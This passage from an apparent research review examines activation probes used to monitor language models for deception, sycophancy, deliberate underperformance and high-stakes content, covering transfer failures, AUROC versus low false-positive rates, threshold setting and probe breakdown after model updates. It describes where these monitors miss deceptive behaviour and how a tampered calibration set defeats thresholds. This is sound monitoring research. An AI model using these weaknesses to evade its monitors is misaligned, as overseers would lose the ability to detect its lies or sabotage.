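A probe trained on honest answers does not always follow the expected answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value every time, and ally-trained probes on them had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true value. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had described the same ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, with more encouraging results. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's if they read a middle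 layer. Results from later layers were less predictable. In the flag game, too, ally-trained probes that reversed at the final layer ranked rival trials perfectly at earlier layers.

An ordinary held-out test may not show which kind of probe a researcher has. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares two probes for Llama-3.1-8B whose training data used different system prompts. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

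### Transfer of the wrong property

A probe can also transfer to a new topic because the new data contains the same confound as its training data. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models solve maths problems and name film actors, then asked each model to judge its own answers. A model usually accepts its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect answers the model would accept.

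Lu separated correctness from acceptance by using answers that were correct but rejected and answers that were wrong but accepted. A correctness probe should score the correct but rejected answers higher. Lu took the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers in one subject, then used this direction to rank both groups of answers in the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank the wrong but accepted answers higher.

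Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and for the model's own judgement. The judgement direction transferred between maths and films above chance for every model, while the correctness direction was below chance every time. Successful transfer to a new subject is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects correctness. The probe may instead be tracking the model's judgement, in which case it would tend to approve the confident mistakes an operator wants to catch. Lu included only confident judgements, and only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, so the results do not show how often judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use.

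The obvious remedy is to build a test for each suspected cue. von Klinski and colleagues built three for lie detectors, and in each one the truth goes against a different cue:

| Cue | How the test turns it against the truth |
|---|---|
| Probability | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more likely |
| A character's belief | The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
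| Obedience | The prompt asks for square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them |

On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine earlier probes in the comparison failed at least one of the three tests. As a group, they did worst on the obedience test, where eight had AUROCs below 0.4. The ninth scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on the test of a character's belief. The researchers' own probe, which they designed to ignore obedience, scored 1.000 on all three.

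These tests are the best use of new data as a control, because the researchers know which link each one breaks. But they cover only cues someone has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" had a nearly perfect AUROC on all three tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other cues probably remain to be found.

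### What a failed transfer means

If a probe fails on new data, an operator knows not to rely on it there, but the failure is harder to interpret as evidence about what the model encodes. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a report and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on each of these datasets reached at least 0.869, so the activations did contain the information.

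Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into their 100 directions of greatest variation and searched for the ones that transferred. A probe trained on role-play but restricted to 13 of these directions reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the insider-trading reports. This is an upper limit, since the search used labels from the reports. When a language model instead picked 19 directions from their descriptions, without seeing the reports, the AUROC still rose to 0.881. On deliberate underperformance, the same method reached only 0.662. The original probe had relied mostly on directions specific to the role-play data.

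Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. Low transfer therefore meant only that training on one kind of data had not found a general truth direction, not that the direction was missing.

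*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes an extreme case from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. On the collection's dataset about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected the lies.

Another possibility is that the new data contain a different behaviour under the same name. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* examines this for deception in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers compared their probes for 16 types of deception with a baseline probe trained on a general pair of honest and dishonest instructions. They then had a language model write a test set for each type. The matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of the 16 cases but ranked among the top three probes in only eight, so a probe's label is only a rough guide to what it detects.

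On ten test sets from earlier studies, the baseline had a mean AUROC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Using the type probe that turned out to be best for each set would have raised the mean to 0.797, but an operator cannot choose probes after seeing the answers. Luck in picking the best of 16 probes explains only part of the gain, since the probe that scored best on half of a test set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. Choosing one probe in advance for all ten sets raised the mean only to 0.721.

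One example suggests why the baseline failed. The model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about faults in the 737 MAX. The baseline probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the confusion between truth and the expected answer in the flag game.

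These results are evidence against treating "deception" as a single target, although the probes for six of the types, including evasion and forgery, gave closely correlated scores. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen detected lies in two other model families, and that a probe trained on English lies had a mean AUROC of 1.000 in four other languages. This transfer is impressive, but testing in a new language does not by itself separate lying from following a request to lie. An operator should test a probe on the kinds of deception that matter in deployment, because a good average score on other kinds gives little assurance that the probe will detect these.

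### Directions that depend on the prompt

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also reports on 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while layer explained 2.7%. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar dependence in research on evaluation awareness.

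Researchers in that field often subtract a model's average activation for prompts that resemble ordinary use from its average for prompts that announce a test. They then measure how well the resulting direction separates the two kinds of prompts in another dataset. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text the same throughout. The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across all layers.

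Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both of their results lie within this range. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

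The directions also changed with the pair of prompts used to build them. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It was 0.9995 for directions built from the same pair of prompts and different tasks, but only 0.37 for directions built from different pairs. Testing on more examples cannot fix this, because a larger test set only gives a more precise score for the same direction. Noël recommends building directions from many prompts and reporting the score for each.

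Noël tested the directions on data from a different source than the data used to derive them, so this was already a test on new data. Yet a classifier that only counted words could separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, mostly because the test prompts were multiple-choice questions. The same kind of cue had misled Devbunova's standard probe.

Noël therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. One of the earlier studies had built its direction by averaging 204 differences between paired prompts. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging, which removes any consistent meaning, and changed nothing else. These meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190 and the meaningless directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format.

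Random directions scored so well because the measure takes the best layer and counts a reversed ranking as a success, which usually puts them above zero. With an ordinary AUROC at a layer fixed in advance, they would average about 0.5, and the control would add much less. Mallen and colleagues took a similar precaution by comparing their probes with ten million random ones, after letting each random probe reverse its scores if that helped on the training data.

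### Which controls new data can replace

| Older control | Can a test on new data replace it? |
|---|---|
| Control task | Yes, if the new data share nothing the probe could have memorised and the score has a known chance level |
| Text-only classifier | Only if the cues in the text no longer predict the label |
| Random-model baseline | No, because a probe on an untrained model might transfer too |
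| Capacity limit or description length | No, but a detector does not need one |
| Intervention | No, because a probe can transfer without the model using the information |

The first two rows cover most of what an operator needs from the controls. A text-only classifier is still worth running when nobody can be sure that the new data break the link.

New data can still inform a claim about encoding if the researcher also changes the model. Ying and colleagues tested probes for other kinds of truth on sycophantic lies in Llama 70B. The AUROC was 0.74 before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 after, which suggests that this training moved the activations for sycophantic lies further from those for other falsehoods.

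Some encoding studies do not measure accuracy, so a new test set cannot replace the control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measures how closely the directions a probe uses align with those that affect the model's training loss. The researchers subtract the alignment measured on a control task, because alignment could also come from the model's ability to memorise words.

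Interventions are the hardest to replace, since the direction that transfers best may have little influence on the model. In the flag game, probes trained on both kinds of trial predicted the true value perfectly. But adding their direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse.

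## Whether AUROC measures what a monitor needs

Most of the tests on new data described above report AUROC, which is the average TPR over every FPR from 0% to 100%. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless conversations uses only the first hundredth of that range, so the score depends mostly on thresholds that this operator would never choose.

Two invented probes illustrate the problem:

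- Probe A scores 2% of the harmless conversations above every harmful one and the other 98% below every harmful one. Its AUROC is 0.98, but at an FPR of 1% it catches nothing.
- Probe B scores half the harmful conversations above every harmless one and cannot tell the other half from harmless ones. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but at an FPR of 1% it catches just over half of the harmful conversations.

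Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a milder case with a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Gao retrained the probe with an objective that counted only performance at false positive rates (FPRs) below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to give an FPR of 10%, the share of refusals caught rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results and treats this result as exploratory. A similar attempt targeting an FPR of 5% made detection much worse.

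*PSA*, a post for people who build classifiers for misaligned behaviour, recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting TPR against FPR on logarithmic scales, which spread out the low rates.

### A million conversations

The textbook chapter *ROC Curves and AUC* points out that TPR and FPR are each calculated within one class, so neither depends on how common harmful texts are. An operator, however, receives a single stream of flags. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, does depend on the base rate *π*, the share of all texts that are harmful:

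precision = *π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR)

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. Half of their test data was high-stakes, so about 98% of the flags at that threshold would be correct. Suppose a probe with the same rates is run on a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. It would flag 43 of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision would be 43/10,042, or about 0.4%.

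Blocking every flagged conversation would cut off nearly 10,000 innocent users to stop 43 dangerous conversations. Having human reviewers read the flagged conversations instead, at three minutes each, would take about 500 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.004% with no loss of detection. McKenzie and colleagues' six outside test sets contain only about 3,200 low-stakes texts, far too few to measure a rate that low.

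The same numbers are acceptable for a first filter, because a language model then has to reread only the 10,042 flagged conversations, or 1% of the traffic. If it flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones, about 39 dangerous and 200 harmless conversations remain for human review, a precision of 16%. The 2% figure may be optimistic, because harmless conversations that a probe misclassifies could also be harder for a language model to classify.

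The filter's main weakness is that 57 dangerous conversations never reach the second stage. An operator can reduce that number by lowering the probe's threshold, so that the language model rereads more conversations. At an FPR of 20%, the language model would still not have to process about 80% of the traffic.

### Five probes at a false positive rate of 1%

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports AUROC and TPR at a 1% FPR side by side. It covers five probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours. Two use the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and two use logistic regression. In each pair, one probe reads the last token and the other averages over tokens. The fifth is an attention probe.

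Each training pair for the deception probes used the same true fact, cut off before its last five words, once after a system prompt that described the assistant as honest and once after one that described it as deceptive. The test data combined 742 answers from role-played characters with a reason to lie and 54 answers from AI Liar, a set of scenarios in which the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. The high-stakes probes were trained on McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic messages and tested on the Anthropic conversations, one of their outside test sets.

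In the sycophancy examples, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and the assistant either agrees with a false claim or states the truth. The probes were trained on topics such as cities and companies and tested on arithmetic. Each cell gives the AUROC on the new data, then the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.696 / 3.3% | 0.687 / 2.5% | 0.879 / 20.0% |
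| Difference of averages, all tokens | 0.679 / 1.8% | 0.737 / 2.3% | 0.802 / 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 / 2.3% | 0.686 / 5.5% | 0.847 / 5.2% |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.722 / 7.5% | 0.774 / 5.1% | 0.825 / 4.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.685 / 5.5% | 0.755 / 7.3% | 0.861 / 5.0% |

The deception probes have AUROCs from about 0.57 to 0.72, most of them well above chance, yet none catches more than 8% of the deceptive answers. AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing a probe. The two best sycophancy probes differ by only 0.018 in AUROC, but one catches four times as many cases as the other. Among the high-stakes probes, the one with the highest AUROC does not have the highest TPR.

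The problem also appears on further messages from the training source, where two of the probes had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968 but caught 39.8% and 68.4% of the high-stakes messages. The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.996 there and caught 94.4%, compared with 7.3% on the outside conversations.

The study nevertheless uses AUROC as its main measure, on the grounds that ranking is what matters in monitoring and that no fixed threshold is comparable across probes or datasets. These are good reasons to avoid accuracy, but not to prefer AUROC to TPR at a fixed FPR, which also depends only on the ranking.

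These TPRs are imprecise. The deception pool has 398 honest answers, so an FPR of 1% allows only three false alarms, and a few unusual answers could change the TPR a lot. The study gives confidence intervals for AUROC but not for TPR. Pooling also hides a large difference between the two sources. Four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on AI Liar, while none exceeded 0.706 on role-playing. The sycophancy probes may partly detect agreement, because the study did not test separately whether they could tell false agreement from honest agreement.

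The model is also small. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached about 0.96 on the conversations where this probe reached 0.755. The low detection rates are therefore weak evidence about the best available probes.

### Setting a threshold in advance

Reporting TPR at exactly 1% FPR assumes that someone can find the threshold that gives that FPR. Researchers can find it using the test labels, but an operator has to choose a threshold beforehand. Gao tested how well choosing it beforehand works for AI agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing a hidden malicious instruction. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times. Gao used probes on the agent's activations just after the tool's text arrived to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction.

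Gao set the thresholds on 100 separate cases, aiming for 95% confidence that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in at most 5% or 10% of new cases. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. At the 5% threshold, it caught no unsafe attempts in the 38 cases that had them. At the 10% threshold, it caught unsafe attempts in four of those cases, still without a false alarm. The poor result at the 5% threshold was therefore partly due to setting the threshold higher than the test data required, and not only to poor ranking.

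The main probe, which read only the last token, had the opposite problem. Its threshold was set for a 10% false alarm rate but produced 18.7%, and adding information from the text raised this to 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. Gao describes the evidence as insufficient because 38 cases had an unsafe attempt, and the planned minimum was 40.

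In two other settings, the 5% thresholds kept false alarms within the limit. Monitors that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957 for high-stakes messages and caught 64% of them. For refusals, the AUROC was 0.935 and the monitors caught 72%.

Agents also give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If a harmless task includes *n* independent checks, each with false positive rate *p*, the chance of at least one alarm is

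1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5% and independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. Real checks on one task are rarely independent, and for ten of them the true chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Testing more individual steps would not narrow that range. The operator has to measure false alarms per task, because a reviewer or a user has to deal with each interrupted task.

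Even a sound procedure for setting a threshold needs enough harmless examples. The strictest usable threshold is the highest score among *m* harmless calibration cases. If more than a share *α* of all harmless cases would exceed that threshold, the chance that none of the *m* did so is at most (1 − *α*)^*m*. To bring this chance below 5%, the procedure needs 59 independent cases for an FPR of 5% and 299 for an FPR of 1%. In Gao's test with web-browsing agents, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

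### Thresholds after a model update

A probe can also fail when the operator updates the model it monitors. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then applied 12 kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its weights with fewer bits, and others fine-tuned it on new examples. With four detection tasks, six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

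AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of comparisons after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization. These drops mean that the probes became worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons, against 8% for probes trained to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC also understated some of the damage. For high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, while the median TPR at a 1% FPR fell by almost 12 percentage points.

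The information was usually still in the activations but had moved. In a sample of 42 comparisons, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without new labels, by running the same texts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This restored enough AUROC in all 111 cases that needed a repair.

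*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested what happens if the operator keeps the old threshold, which Duan did not report. Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 updates between publicly released models. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

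The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one, yet no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base model, which was trained only to continue text. In the case where the false positive rate fell, a newer version of Mistral's instruction-following model replaced an older one. The true positive rate also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

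Here the scores still separated harmful from harmless inputs, but the old threshold no longer worked. Suppose the harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations of the harmless scores, the AUROC stays the same but the FPR rises to about 15%. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In the second group of updates, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests across layers.

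The total of 11 failures probably exaggerates the risk for a typical operator. Eight of them come from the first group of updates, which all began with a base model and used text without chat formatting. Eight updates in the second group began with a model already trained to follow instructions. False alarms more than doubled after one of these eight updates and more than halved after another.

The two studies also differ on how often ranking fails. By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 probes had gone stale. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model themselves, the median AUROC fell by about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's comparable tests. They cannot explain the difference, because the models, data and tasks all differed between the studies.

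A failed threshold is easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model in the first group and chose a new threshold from their scores. This brought the average FPR to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. The stored prompts have to be safe from tampering. When Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold rose so far that the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Mapping the activations back, as Duan did, was a less reliable way to correct the FPR. With one type of map, the FPR was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

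### The same model run twice

Even without an update, a model can compute different activations for the same text. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many texts the hardware processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how these rounding differences affect 768 probes for spam and for the sentiment of film reviews, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

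A probe's classification differed between two runs for 0.076% of the texts when the probe was applied to the last token of the prompt, and for 2.8% when it was applied to the twentieth generated token. Most of the changes at the twentieth token came from differences in the generated text. A tiny rounding difference can make the model generate a different word, after which the two runs continue differently. Classifications changed for 12.9% of the texts where the generated tokens differed and for 0.15% of those where they matched.

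The ranking and the threshold both still worked, with AUROC changing by at most 0.0005 and the TPR at a 1% FPR by at most 0.34 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of the changed verdicts. It moved by 0.31 points at the twentieth token, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they are used on harder examples and with stricter thresholds. Someone investigating a flagged conversation should therefore run the probe on the stored text, because the model may produce different words if it generates its answer again.

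### What each metric leaves out

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of correct answers at one threshold | Whether the errors are misses or false alarms |
| Selectivity | How much better a probe does on real labels than on random ones | Errors on new data, and cues the control task does not cover |
| Description length | How many bits the labels take to send, including the cost of learning the probe | Which examples the probe gets wrong at a given threshold |
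| AUROC | How often a harmful text scores above a harmless one | The threshold, and most of what happens at low FPRs |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | The share caught if the threshold is in exactly the right place | Whether an operator can find that threshold and keep it there |
| TPR and FPR at a threshold fixed in advance | The errors an operator would see on data like the test data | How well the probe could do with a better threshold |

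The Mistral base model's update shows how much the choice matters. The update made the probe slightly worse. With the threshold reset to an FPR of 1%, the TPR was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, which looks harmless. At the old threshold, the TPR rose to 79.1%, which looks like an improvement unless the FPR of 15% is also reported.

Selectivity and description length could not have revealed the misplaced threshold, because neither uses a threshold for flagging harmful texts. They suit claims about what a representation encodes, where nobody has to act on the classification of a single text. When a test set is too small to measure low false positive rates, as with the 27 honest answers in AI Liar, AUROC is useful both for these claims and for claims about what a classifier catches.

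An operator needs the base rate in deployment to calculate precision, and none of these metrics provides it. The base rate can also be hard to estimate. If 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.
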